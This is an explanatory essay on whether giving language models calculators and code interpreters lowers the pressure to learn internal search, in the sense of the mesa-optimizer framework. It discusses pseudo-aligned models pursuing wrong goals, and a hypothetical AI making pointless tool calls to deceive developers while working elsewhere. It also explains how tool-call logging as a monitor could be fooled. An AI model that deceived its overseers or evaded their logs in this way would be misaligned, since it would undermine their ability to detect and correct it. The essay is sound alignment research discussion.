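# Whether giving language models calculators and code interpreters reduces the pressure to learn internal search

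## Internal search, mesa-optimizers and tool calls

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It gets its abilities from training, in which a procedure, usually gradient descent, adjusts billions of numerical weights until the network's outputs score well on some measure. The network is unreliable at arithmetic on its own, so developers now commonly connect it to outside programs, known as tools, such as a calculator that multiplies numbers for it or a code interpreter that runs programs it has written.

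Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have argued that tools also matter for safety. They worry that training might produce a network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, and that this objective might differ from the intended one. They argue that an outside program that does part of the work lowers the pressure toward search, meaning the improvement in training performance that a little more internal search would bring. Whether this holds for tools as narrow as a calculator depends on what counts as search, and on what happens to the network during a tool call and the training around it.

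### What counts as an optimizer

The terms in this section come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans, policies or similar candidates for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A planning algorithm is an optimizer because it searches possible plans for ones that do well, and so is gradient descent, because it searches through possible weights.

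The definition concerns a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues take the same view of image classifiers, which training has optimized to make few errors but which in general don't optimize anything while classifying a picture. A language model's correct answer is therefore weak evidence of search, since the network could have produced it another way.

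Machine learning can involve two optimizers. The base optimizer is the training process, which selects the network's weights by how well the network performs on the base objective, such as the average reward it earns. If the resulting network itself searches internally for options that score well on an objective, it is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for "below", as the counterpart of *meta*), and that objective is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever the base optimizer found that produced good performance in training, rather than something a person specified. The mesa-optimizer is the whole network running a certain kind of algorithm, not a small agent inside it.

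Many networks will have no mesa-objective because they run on heuristics. A heuristic is a learned rule that maps a situation to a response without comparing alternatives. The paper's biological example is plants, which respond in ways that evolution selected and do not compare alternatives themselves. Tic-tac-toe is another example. A short list of rules gives perfect play, so a network that has learned the rules does not need to look ahead.

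Internal search is a computation inside the network that considers several candidate outputs or plans and picks one by how well it scores on an objective represented in the network. One example is TreeQN, a game-playing agent whose designers built a tree search into the network, so that it predicts where different actions lead before it estimates their value. Hubinger and colleagues, who cite TreeQN, suggest that a sufficiently expressive network without this built-in structure could learn a similar algorithm from training alone.

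"Risks from Learned Optimization" acknowledges that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. This, together with the difficulty of reading a network's algorithm off its weights, makes it hard to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer. The paper also leaves open whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent pursuit of a goal, the paper's ultimate concern. A real network might be a borderline case, comparing two options at one point in its computation and following fixed rules everywhere else.

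### Why a wrong mesa-objective is a safety concern

Suppose developers train an agent to navigate mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. An agent that searches for doors and an agent that searches for red things earn the same reward, so training does not favor either. In a new maze with a blue door and other objects that are red, the agent that searches for red things will still navigate skilfully, but to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues call this pseudo-alignment. A powerful system that failed in the same way could competently pursue a goal nobody chose, and its good results in training would have given no warning. One remedy would be to prevent mesa-optimizers from arising. The paper discusses several conditions that make them more or less likely. The condition closest to the later argument about tools is hard-coded optimization,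 in which programmers write the search procedure themselves.

### One tool call, step by step

In *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, a lecture from a course on training language models, Lambert uses the example of a request to print π to 50 digits without reciting them from memory. With a code interpreter, the exchange goes as follows.

1. The developer places a description of the available tools in the model's input, with the name of each tool and the arguments it accepts.
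2. The model generates text as usual. At some point this text is a tool call: here, a short Python program that computes π, set between markers that identify it as code.
3. A runtime, which is ordinary software around the model, detects the call and executes the program.
4. The runtime adds the program's output, the digits of π, to the model's input.
5. The model continues from this longer input. It may give its answer or write another call, in which case the cycle repeats.

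Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the same loop and stresses that the model never runs anything itself. The call runs on either the developer's machine or Anthropic's servers. In both cases, the network emits a request and later receives new text in its input.

Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, who trained models to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter, write the loop as three equations. With *q* for the problem and *h*ₜ for everything written so far, they amount to:

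*c*ₜ = *f*(*q*, *h*ₜ; θ)

*r*ₜ = *I*(*c*ₜ)

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ with *c*ₜ and *r*ₜ added

The network *f*, with weights θ, writes the code *c*ₜ. The interpreter *I* runs the code and returns the result *r*ₜ. Both are added to the text, and the network continues from there. The interpreter does not depend on θ, so training can change which program the model writes and how it uses the result, but not how Python multiplies numbers.

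### How training rewards tool use, and what it leaves out

Developers can teach tool use by having a model imitate worked examples, a method called supervised fine-tuning. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with the tools switched on and a checker scores each attempt. The score usually depends only on the final answer. Bai and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, on about 38,000 mathematics problems. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use a search engine, rewarding final answers that exactly matched a reference string, with no separate reward for well-formed calls. The learning algorithm raises the probability of what the model wrote in attempts that did better than expected, and lowers it in attempts that did worse.

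A correct product therefore earns the same reward whether the network computed it in a single step, wrote out a long multiplication or called a calculator. Such a reward neither penalizes nor favours internal search. If tools discourage search, it must be because calling them produces right answers more often, since training strengthens whichever method has the higher success rate. Jin and colleagues' experiment shows that training on this signal alone can move a model toward using a tool. After about the first 100 training steps, their model called the search engine more and more often while its reward rose substantially.

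There is a further detail with some bearing on the argument. The transcript of an attempt mixes text that the model wrote with text that the runtime inserted. Developers usually mask the inserted part, which means that they exclude it from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Without the safeguards that practical algorithms add, the masked loss for one transcript is:

*L* = − Σₜ *m*ₜ *A*ₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | everything before *y*ₜ) / Σₜ *m*ₜ

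Here *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*, *p* is the probability that the network assigns to it, and *A*ₜ measures how much better or worse than expected the attempt went. The mask *m*ₜ is 1 where the model wrote the token and 0 where the tool did. Tool output never serves as a target, but it stays in the input and so influences everything the model writes afterwards.

The usual reason for masking tool output is stability. The model did not choose the tool's words, so it makes little sense to reinforce them as the model's own. Bai and colleagues mask interpreter output to keep the model from learning "unstable and variable outputs", and Lambert gives the rule that a model must not learn to predict the external system. *AgentMath* (2025), which describes another mathematical system with a code interpreter, extends the practice to supervised fine-tuning so that the model does not memorize results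 the interpreter will supply.

Masking can greatly improve performance. Jin and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with and without it, and the average score over seven question-answering tests was 0.431 with masking and 0.343 without. Those tests involved retrieved passages, which are long and varied, so the gap might well be smaller for a calculator, which returns a few digits. *Tool-Star* (2025) reports a more drastic case, in which the reward of a 3-billion-parameter model using both retrieval and Python soon collapsed to −1 without masking. It suggests that feedback from several tools may destabilize training more than feedback from one.

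The mask matters for internal search because it removes a direct incentive to compute answers internally. In ordinary training on text, the network has to predict the answer to a multiplication like any other token, and it will predict it better if it can multiply. If the same digits arrive as masked calculator output, that incentive disappears at those positions. Any remaining incentive is indirect. If anticipating a result helps the network write a better program, for example, the reward for the final answer can still favour the ability to anticipate it.

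Not every developer uses masking. In *CWM* (2025), Meta's researchers trained the model on many recorded runs of a Python interpreter so that it could simulate code execution step by step. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) kept the usual reward but added a second loss for predicting what the environment would return after each action. This raised a small model's success rate on simulated household tasks from 70.0 to 77.9 percent. *Model What Matters* (2026) proposes a variant that applies the added loss only to selected observations. Lu and colleagues tested household, shopping and web search tasks, so their gains are weak evidence about calculators. They do show that masking is a design choice, and that a developer who drops it in a controlled way can train a network to model its tools.

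### Three places where a computation can happen

If a user asks a model for the shortest route through five towns, the model could compare the 120 possible orders in its activations, in its written chain of thought or in an outside program.

The model could compare routes in its activations, the numbers that the network computes, layer by layer, to produce each token. It would then represent several routes and their lengths and choose one before writing anything about them. It could also compare routes in its chain of thought, the text it produces before its final answer, by listing them, adding up the distances and picking the smallest total. A reader could follow every step. With a code interpreter, the model could instead write a few lines of Python that try all 120 orders, and then read the result.

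By convention, "internal" here refers only to the activations. The 2019 definition leaves this boundary unsettled. Hubinger and colleagues refer to search inside "the system" and wrote before models routinely reasoned in text, while Lambert now describes a language model as the weights, tools and surrounding software together. Under that broader description, a model with a route-finding script is a system that searches, even if its network does not. The narrower boundary is more useful here because the safety argument is about what training builds into the weights.

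The boundary is sometimes hard to apply, because a network's activations produce every word of its written chain of thought, and a network that writes down two options may have compared others internally before writing the first.

### Probes and activation interventions

The definition depends on internal structure, so researchers have to examine a network's activations, not just its behaviour, to determine whether it searches. Two methods are common.

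A probe is a simple classifier trained to read particular information from a network's activations. In the maze example, a researcher would run the agent through many mazes, record its activations and train the probe to predict the location of the nearest red object from them. If the probe succeeds on mazes it was not trained on, the activations contain that information in an easily accessible form. The agent may not use the information, however, and a sufficiently powerful probe may compute the answer from cruder information. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with controls, such as probes trained on the activations of an untrained network.

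An activation intervention changes a network's activations during a run to test whether a representation causes behaviour. In patching, the researcher copies activations from one run into another, for instance from a maze with the red object on the left into a maze with the object on the right. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen pattern of numbers to the activations. If either change makes the agent turn left, the altered representation plays a part in its choice. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. A strong intervention can also push the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce.

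To find internal search with these methods, a researcher would have to find several candidates in the activations and something that acts as a score for each, not just a trace of the final choice. Raising the score of a rejected candidate would also have to make the network choose it.

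## The argument that tools make internal search less likely

The idea that outside computation could keep a network from learning internal search is older than tool-using language models. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) raises it in a short paragraph about programs that themselves search, such as chess engines. Applying the argument to calculators, which do not search, requires a further assumption.

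### Search procedures written by programmers

Hubinger and colleagues describe hard-coded optimization, in which programmers write the search procedure and the trained network supplies only the objective, the score used to compare candidates. The more optimization the explicit procedure performs, the less the network has to perform implicitly. If training builds search into a network because search improves performance, a strong explicit optimizer removes part of the reason for internal search to develop.

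The paper's example is Monte Carlo tree search, which the best chess, Go and shogi programs used at the time. The program explores many continuations from the current position and spends most of its effort on those that look good so far. A neural network estimates which moves are promising and how favourable a position is. The program, not the network, keeps track of the alternatives and picks the move.

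Chess is a good test case because search helps a player so much. A network cannot memorize a good reply to every position during training, but a search can find one for a position that never came up. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that, given reasonable limits on computing power, a network trained to play chess well without a search program would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally. If the network is attached to a search program, it can contribute by judging positions. It might still look a few moves ahead internally to judge them better, but it should gain less from doing so.

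Some readers of the paper disagreed about chess and thought that a large enough network, with enough training, could play well on heuristics alone. If they are right, the hard-coded search in a chess program may not displace learned search, because the network would not have learned to search anyway.

Training also tends to favour compact solutions, and search can be compact. A general method for finding a way through any maze is shorter than turn-by-turn directions through one long maze. A training process that strongly favours short programs might produce a network that searches, even if it was trained on only one maze. If the network already has access to a path-finding program, it doesn't need to store the directions or the method.

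Hubinger and colleagues present this argument as a possibility. They say hard-coded search "might" decrease the benefit of mesa-optimizers, and they report no experiment comparing networks trained with hard-coded search to networks trained without it.

### Optimizers built into networks

Engineers have since built optimizers into networks for reasons unrelated to safety. A common design is the convex optimization layer. Earlier layers of the network produce the numbers that define an optimization problem's objective and constraints, and a conventional solver finds the best solution and passes it to the next layer. Training the network by gradient descent requires calculating how the solution would change if the problem changed slightly, and researchers have adapted standard solvers to do this. Training can then improve the problem the network gives the solver, while the solver's procedure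 stays as the programmers wrote it.

Such layers have been used in robotics, vehicle control and energy systems. In one power-grid application, a neural network models the unpredictable output of renewable sources, and a solver computes how to generate and transmit electricity efficiently. Gnu-RL, a controller for heating and air conditioning, imitates expert demonstrations to learn how a building responds, and uses an optimizer to plan.

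In language processing, ∂-Explainer also puts a solver on top of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, and trains the two together. The combination did far better than the older solver-based method alone, noticeably better than BERT alone, and marginally better than a version of BERT with 340 million parameters. An explicit optimizer can evidently make up for some missing network capacity, as expected from the 2019 argument. But the comparison is of accuracy, and a smaller network that scores as well as a larger one has not necessarily learned less search.

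An optimizer that programmers wrote is easier to understand and control than one that emerged in training, so building one into a system should help with safety, provided it does not reduce performance. Suppose, for example, that a built-in solver handles only a simplified version of a delivery company's routing problem. A network that learned to search over the full problem would find better routes, so training would still reward learned search, and the company would have a reason to remove the solver.

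The success of built-in solvers makes them look more practical as a remedy, but it also makes mesa-optimizers seem more likely. Around 2019, some people argued that if optimizing at run time were worth much to a network, engineers would be adding optimizers on purpose, and apparently they weren't. Now that engineers do add them, this objection is weaker, and it is more plausible that a general-purpose network would gain from learning to optimize on its own.

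### Handing over a tool known to be safe

*Give the AI safe tools*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the idea to tools that developers give an AI system. It uses "tool" broadly, for anything that helps a system with its task, including structures that form inside the network, such as a mesa-optimizer. The concern is that some tools are useful for many tasks, that the easiest versions to find are dangerous, and that nothing in the system favours the safe versions. The system will then probably develop the dangerous versions because they work.

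The post describes three responses. Developers could make the dangerous tool useless, for example by not training a narrow system in a multiplayer environment, where it would benefit from modelling other minds. They could bias training toward safe versions of the tool. Or they could build a safe version and give it to the system, hoping the system will use it instead of inventing its own.

The post suggests that such a tool could be a known-safe optimizer, for instance one that never suggests a dangerous action, or a program that searches only over simple, non-deceptive programs. It also proposes using language and vision modules that researchers have verified with interpretability methods, so that less of the system remains unexamined. It acknowledges that these are "a lot of if's", but predicts that building safe tools will be easier than indirectly steering a model away from dangerous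 ones.

The post presents the calculator as a test of whether models accept tools at all: could developers make GPT better at arithmetic by giving it a calculator during training? It would be a hopeful sign if a model readily used the tools it was given, and a bad one if it ignored them and built its own. The post does not claim that arithmetic is a kind of search, or that a calculator would keep a mesa-optimizer from forming.

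Later work, including that of Jin and colleagues with a search engine, offers encouraging evidence that models will use a tool that raises their reward. This modest finding leaves open whether a model would delegate its planning to an optimizer as readily as it delegates a lookup.

### The argument for calculators and code interpreters

For narrow tools, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training produces internal search only where search improves performance.
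2. Tools take over computation that the network would otherwise learn to do itself.
3. That computation is search, or it replaces search.
4. What remains for the network, choosing tools and combining their results, needs no search.

Therefore, a network trained with tools is less likely to become a mesa-optimizer.

Premise 1 comes from the 2019 paper, which treats mesa-optimization as something training selects when it is useful for the task. The paper gives a simple mathematical model of when that happens, in which the diversity of the environment is a central factor. The premise also covers tasks that don't look like planning problems. Hubinger and colleagues point out that people often act as optimizers, so a network that learns to reason about people may acquire machinery it can also use to optimize. They add that a model of people could help with any data that people produced. This is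 a problem for the argument about tools, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. A calculator does little to help a network predict what a chess commentator or a military strategist will write next, so any pressure toward search that comes from modeling people would remain.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* challenges the argument differently, by claiming that the programs gradient descent selects in realistic environments are much less likely to involve search than people commonly believe. It uses "search" in nearly the same sense as here, and admits that we don't really know what shape those programs take. If the claim is right, premise 1 can still be true, but the conclusion is much less interesting, because a tool cannot relieve much pressure toward search if there was little to begin with.

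Premise 2 is a claim about what would have happened without the tool. If a network was never going to learn to multiply ten-digit numbers, a calculator gives it results it could not have produced, without replacing any ability it would have learned. Experiments are needed to show how much computation a tool displaces and how much it adds.

Extending the argument from optimizers to calculators depends on premise 3. Tree search, a convex solver and a known-safe optimizer all compare candidates and return a good one, so when a network relies on them, search has by definition moved out of the network. A calculator applies a fixed procedure to two numbers without comparing candidates. Unless the network would have used search to do the arithmetic, or the arithmetic somehow makes a search unnecessary, the calculator replaces a different kind of computation.

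A game from the online discussion of the 2019 paper illustrates the difference. The player starts with a random string of characters. On each of ten turns, the player adds A or B to the string, and a scrambling function called SHA-256 replaces the result with a code of fixed length. The player wins if the first binary digit of the last code is 1. Because changing a single letter alters the code unpredictably, there is no known rule of thumb for choosing which letter to add. To do better than chance, the player has to try out the 1,024 possible sequences until one wins.

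A tool that only computes SHA-256 performs a narrow computation, with a fixed procedure and no goal. It returns a code for each string it receives, but the language model still has to choose which strings to try and recognize a winning sequence, either in its activations or in its written chain of thought. The tool may even make search more useful, since a model that cannot compute the function has no way to check a sequence. A code interpreter could instead loop over all 1,024 sequences and return one that wins, so that the comparison happens outside the network. Whether premise 3 holds for a code interpreter therefore depends on the program the model writes.

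Premise 4 is also new to the case of tool calls. In a chess program with hard-coded search, the search procedure runs the network on each position and then selects the move. The programmers have fixed when the search runs and how its result becomes a move, so the network makes neither decision. In a language model with tools, the network decides whether to call a program, which one to call and what to do with the answer. Even if every tool were a perfect optimizer, the network would still have to make those decisions, and it might make them by comparing alternatives.

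The sources give fairly direct support to the claim that a strong external optimizer would weaken the case for an internal one. They support the same claim about calculators only by analogy, and premises 3 and 4 need separate evidence.

### Less search and less risk

Even if tools do make internal search less common, that would not by itself show that they reduce the risk from misaligned AI. When the 2019 paper appeared as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI alignment, a reader asked how hard-coded optimization would help, given that the danger comes from a wrong objective. The answer was that it might prevent mesa-optimization from happening at all. The argument was not that it would improve a mesa-optimizer's objective.

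Moving search out of the learned part of a system can remove the mesa-optimizer but leave the wrong objective. Suppose the programmers of the earlier maze agent, which trained only with red doors, give it a hard-coded route planner and let a network learn which destinations to value. If the network learns to value red things, the planner will find excellent routes to red things. Under the paper's terminology, this system would not be a mesa-optimizer, because nobody trained the search procedure. It would still go to the wrong place as competently as an agent that had learned to plan.

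Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, replied that the main benefit of hard-coding the optimizer is access to the objective. Programmers who write the optimizer know where the learned objective enters it, so they can train that part directly toward the goal they want or force it to take a certain form. When the search is learned as well, the objective could be anywhere in an enormous model's weights. Mikulik says this benefit depends on the parts learning what their designers intended and on no other mesa-optimizer developing alongside the hard-coded one. He also says the approach does not completely solve the problem, because the learned objective may still be very wrong in situations unlike those in training.

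The paper suggests that developers could use this access by training a model to predict the reward and connecting it to a powerful hard-coded optimizer. Ordinary training is based on a network's behaviour, so it doesn't correct a wrong objective that happens to produce good behaviour. Training a reward predictor corrects wrong predictions even when they would have led to good actions. But the training data still limit what the predictor can learn. If the reward is for reaching doors and every door in the data is red, a model that predicts a reward for reaching red things may make no errors in training, and the optimizer will then pursue the wrong reward.

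Hard-coded optimization may also both make learned search less likely and lead to a better objective if search is learned anyway, whereas other measures can improve one and worsen the other. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a penalty on computing time, for example, would discourage learned search but would also make any mesa-optimizer that did arise more likely to pursue a convenient proxy, because working out the real objective takes time.

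Little of this carries over to a calculator. The network sends it two numbers and an operation, so there is no objective for a programmer to inspect or train. A code interpreter offers somewhat more, because a developer can read the programs the model writes. If the model writes a program to find the shortest route, the developer can see from the line that adds up the distances what the program minimizes. But that line doesn't show why the model wanted the route, since a model with a harmful objective could write the same one.

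The four premises are therefore not enough to support the stronger conclusion that tools reduce the risk from misalignment. That conclusion also requires a reason to think that a network without internal search is less likely to pursue a bad goal, which the 2019 paper leaves open. It must also account for the possibility that a network that has learned an undesirable heuristic may do more harm with a code interpreter than without one, whether or not it searches internally.

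### How the safe-tools proposal could fail

*Give the AI safe tools* describes three ways its proposal could fail, and credits Nicholas Schiefer and Evan Hubinger with pointing out problems of this kind. The first is that the AI becomes so much more capable than its developers that it can build a better tool than the one they gave it. It might then skip the safe tool, even though it is always available. This risk is more serious when the tool is an optimizer than when it is a calculator. A network could improve on a correct calculator only in speed or convenience, whereas almost any planner for real-world problems leaves room for a better one.

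A model might also struggle to use the tool if developers cannot find an easy way for it to structure the inputs and process the outputs. According to the post, this is less likely for very powerful systems but could hinder research on smaller ones. Narrow tools have the advantage here too, because a multiplication is easy to write down. To use a general optimizer, a model would have to state its options, its constraints and a measure of success, and many tasks do not come in that form. If the model had to work out a good measure of success for each new task, it might do much of the difficult thinking before it called the optimizer.

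The third possibility is that the AI uses the tool in ways nobody expected. The post gives a hypothetical example in which developers provide an ineffective tool but strongly reward its use, so the AI makes it a component of a more effective and dangerous one. This failure worries the post's author most, since it seems the hardest to detect or plan for. A code interpreter is more exposed to it than a calculator because its purpose is to let the model build new programs.

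To guard against the first failure, the post proposes that developers log tool use. It says that if a model stops using its tools when developers scale it up, they should be quite worried and use interpretability methods to find out what it is doing instead. Logging takes little extra work, since the runtime already handles every call. Developers would still have to interpret a drop in calls, because a larger model might stop using a tool to multiply 12 by 15 once it has learned the answer, which involves no search.

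The post also considers an AI that keeps calling the tools to deceive its developers while doing the real work elsewhere. According to the post, this is less likely than ordinary deception because the deceiver would be an inner tool built by the AI, and it would have to know a great deal about its surroundings to realize that its survival depended on sending valid but pointless queries to a distant part of the system. This reply is persuasive only if the mesa-optimizer is a small component with limited knowledge of the rest of the system. In the 2019 paper, however, the mesa-optimizer is the whole network, which in a language model reads the tool descriptions and writes the calls.

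A model could also make pointless tool calls without any deception. If developers reward it for calling a tool, as in the post's third scenario, training will encourage calls even when the model doesn't need the results, and the log will still look normal.

Logging tool calls works best when the tool does the same job as the internal structure developers are worried about. If a model is given a safe planning tool and stops using it on hard planning problems, it may well be planning in some other way. Calculator logs contain no comparable signal, because a network could begin to compare plans internally and still send all its multiplications to the calculator. It would need the products either way.

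## When a tool lowers the return on internal search

The argument about tools assumes that training produces internal search only where search improves performance. If so, a tool reduces the pressure to learn search only when it lowers the benefit of a little more search. Hubinger and colleagues give a small mathematical model of when search is worthwhile. The model doesn't include tools, but they are simple to add. Depending on the tool, the amount of search that training favours can fall, rise or stay the same.

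### The model without tools

The model measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Finding the one good policy (a rule for how to act) among 1,024 takes 10 bits. How to count bits for gradient descent is less obvious, because it doesn't visibly halve anything. Readers raised this problem in comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, the forum version of this part of the paper. One suggestion was to find the fraction of all possible weight settings that perform at least as well as the trained network. If one setting in a million does, training has supplied about 20 bits.

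Reliably reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits, and the paper points out that they can come from two places. Training can supply them in advance by tuning the network's heuristics, or the network can supply them at run time by searching for a good action in the situation it faces. The model has four quantities:

- *N* is the number of distinct instances in the environment, each of which requires a completely different policy.
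- *P* is the total optimization power that training applies, roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- *x* is the number of bits of search that the network does in each instance.
- *f*(*x*) is the part of *P* that training must spend to produce a network capable of that much search. (It has nothing to do with the network *f* in the earlier equations for tool calls.)

The remaining power, *P* − *f*(*x*), goes into tuning heuristics. No two instances share a policy, so training has to divide this remainder among all *N* of them. Search needs no such division, because the network directs all of it at the instance it is in. The total optimization behind each instance is therefore

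(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

and the model assumes that training arrives at the *x* that makes this total largest, as long as *f*(*x*) is no more than *P*.

The paper does not specify *f*. Suppose *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², so each extra unit of search uses more of *P* to learn than the one before. The best *x* is then *N*/2, up to a maximum of 100, where learning to search uses all of *P*.

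| Distinct instances (*N*) | Search per instance (*x*) | Tuning per instance | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9,999.75 | 10,000.25 |
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With one task instance, training puts nearly all its optimization into tuning for that instance, but with a thousand, each would get so little tuning that putting everything into learned search works better. The paper uses this to argue that mesa-optimizers should be expected in diverse environments, though it calls its model a toy with "many questionable simplifying assumptions".

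The pressure toward search is the net gain from adding a little more of it. Extra search adds its own bits but reduces what tuning contributes, so with these numbers the net gain per bit is 1 − 2*x*/*N*, where *x* is the number of bits of search. For *N* = 100, the net gain per bit is 0.6 when the network does 20 bits of search and zero when it does 50.

### Adding a tool

The following extension is not in the paper, and its numbers are illustrations, not measurements. Suppose a tool supplies *b* bits in every instance, however much the network searches, and also multiplies the value of each bit of internal search by *k*. The total becomes

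(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *kx* + *b*

With *f*(*x*) = *x*² the best *x* is now *kN*/2, subject to the same limit on *P*. The tool's own contribution, *b*, has dropped out. For *N* = 100 and *P* = 10,000:

| Tool | Search per instance (*x*) | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 125 |
| Supplies 30 bits and leaves the value of search unchanged | 50 | 155 |
| Supplies 30 bits and multiplies the value of search by 0.6 | 30 | 139 |
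| Supplies no bits and multiplies the value of search by 1.2 | 60 | 136 |

A tool that adds a fixed 30 bits improves the system a great deal but doesn't change the benefit of a little more internal search, because the system gets those bits whether or not the network searches. Showing that a tool does some or even most of the useful work is therefore not enough to show that it reduces the pressure to learn search.

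A lower *k* reduces search. The best *x* falls from 50 to 30 when *k* is 0.6, and rises to 60 when *k* is 1.2. But a tool that only made search less valuable, by lowering *k* to 0.6, would also reduce the system's total from 125 bits to 109, and a network that was free to ignore the tool would do better without it. The tool has to supply at least 16 bits of its own before training would favour using it.

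### Replacing search or making it more valuable

Suppose a model has to choose which of 20 parcels to load into a van so that the van carries as much value as possible within a weight limit. There are about a million possible loads. A model with a code interpreter can write a program that checks all of them and returns the best. Comparing a few loads internally beforehand will then hardly ever improve the answer, so *k* for this kind of internal search falls close to zero.

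A calculator can also raise the return on internal search. Suppose a word problem needs ten steps of arithmetic, and a network gets each step right 90 percent of the time. Even with the right method, it reaches the right answer in only about 35 percent of attempts. If comparing methods internally raises its chance of choosing a sound one from 50 to 80 percent, its success rate without a calculator rises by about 10 percentage points, because arithmetic slips ruin most of the attempts that begin well. With a calculator that removes the slips, the same comparison adds 30 points, so the calculator nearly triples the gain from internal search without doing any of the search itself.

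A comment on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* gives another reason to expect tools and internal search to be complements. Search works well in new situations only if the searcher can accurately determine its options, their consequences and how good those consequences are. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and shogi, can do this because its programmers gave it the rules, which amount to a perfect simulator. The commenter noted that the developers of agents for the video games Dota and StarCraft did not use AlphaZero's approach. The commenter thought that training did most of the optimization for those agents, unless their networks contained undetected mesa-optimizers.

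A code interpreter perfectly answers a limited set of questions, such as what a program prints or whether a number satisfies an equation. A network that predicts these answers badly gains little from search because it would often choose the wrong candidate. Accurate feedback from the interpreter could make search worthwhile. But much of the extra search might happen in the text, with the model testing one candidate per call and reading the result. This would be more search by the whole system, but only partly more internal search.

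The same interpreter can replace one kind of internal search and make another more useful. For example, it can take over the comparison of van loads while making it more important for the network to choose the right thing to compute. A single *k* averages over these effects, so it might stay the same even if the network loses one kind of search and gains another. The safety argument depends on which kind remains, because a network that has stopped comparing van loads but become better at comparing courses of action is not obviously safer.

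Tools may also change how hard search is to learn. Gradient descent improves each part of a network given what the other parts currently do, so the benefit of a new component depends on the components already there. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training may therefore fail to develop something very useful until the things it depends on are in place. They also suggest that a large part of a search algorithm might have to be present before it improves performance at all. A tool that supplied a missing part, such as accurate scores for candidates, could make the rest easier to learn. If it reduced the difficulty of learning to search by a fifth, to 0.8*x*², the best *x* in the example would rise from 50 to 62.5. But if a tool already gave good answers early in training, a partly developed search algorithm might not improve on them, and search might never develop. The toy model can't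 represent this possibility because it assumes that even the smallest amount of search has a net benefit.

### Training that stops at a threshold

So far, training has made the total as large as possible. Suppose instead that it stops once the total reaches 110 bits. With *N* = 100 and no search, tuning supplies 100 bits. Making up the difference takes at least about 11.3 bits of search, slightly more than 10 because learning to search reduces the bits that tuning supplies. A tool that supplies 10 bits makes up the difference alone, so no search is needed. If training maximizes the total, the same tool has no effect on *x*.

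The argument from hard-coded optimization is most convincing when a network has a fixed standard to meet, because the network needs less search of its own if a program already does some. In the paper's mathematical model, training maximizes instead of aiming for a fixed standard, so the argument holds only if explicit optimization also lowers the value of further search.

Actual training has features of both. In the reinforcement learning described earlier, a correct final answer earns a fixed reward. If a model with a calculator solves every training problem, no attempt goes better or worse than expected, so *A*ₜ in the loss is zero and better internal search can't increase the reward. The tool has then removed the pressure toward search, but only for that set of problems. If developers respond to the model's success with harder problems, they raise the threshold. Raising it from 110 to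 120 bits brings the required search back to 11.3 bits, even with the 10-bit tool.

A tool's effect on the pressure to learn internal search depends on whether the tool replaces that search or makes it more valuable, and on whether training keeps improving the network after it is good enough. A calculator might well reduce the pressure if the model trains on a fixed set of school arithmetic problems, but could increase it if the problems keep getting harder and success depends more and more on choosing the right approach.

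### What becomes of the training effort that a tool saves

A network that can call a calculator doesn't have to learn long multiplication, so training can use the saved effort elsewhere. Suppose this frees 2,000 bits, raising *P* from 10,000 to 12,000. With 100 instances, all of the extra power goes into tuning, so each instance gets 20 more bits and *x* stays at 50.

With 1,000 instances, by contrast, training was already using all its power on search, and it stopped at *x* = 100 only because that power ran out. The extra 2,000 bits therefore also go into search, raising *x* to about 109.5. The calculator has taken over work that the network would otherwise have learned to do, as the argument's second premise requires, and the network searches more as a result.

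### A wider range of tasks

The number of instances may change when developers add tools. A model with a code interpreter can take on statistical analysis, simulations and large spreadsheets it couldn't handle alone, so developers have reason to train it on them. If a tool multiplies the value of search by 0.6 but also lets developers double *N* from 100 to 200, the best *x* is 60, higher than without the tool. In this example, increasing *N* by two thirds is enough to cancel the reduction.

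Hubinger and colleagues suggest the opposite policy as a way to avoid mesa-optimizers, which is to keep each system's tasks highly restricted and get general abilities by building many separate systems. That policy would allow a calculator in a narrow tutoring program, but not in a general assistant that also has a dozen other tools.

More tasks do not always mean a larger *N*, however, because *N* counts instances that need different policies. A commenter on the forum post observed that GPT-2, an early language model, did well on many tasks with the same policy of predicting text. Tools might also let one policy cover more tasks. With a code interpreter, a model can solve both a problem about interest rates and one about train speeds by extracting the quantities, writing a short program and reading off the result. If that routine works across most training problems, the code interpreter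 has reduced *N*, and heuristics become more attractive.

According to a footnote in the paper, *N* is somewhat vague because an environment can be divided into instances at several levels. One environment might always have the same broad structure with random details, while another might fall into two very different categories with little variation inside each. It is unclear which has the larger *N*. This is a serious limitation when considering tools, because a code interpreter could easily make tasks more similar at one level while adding new categories at another.

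### Room in the weights

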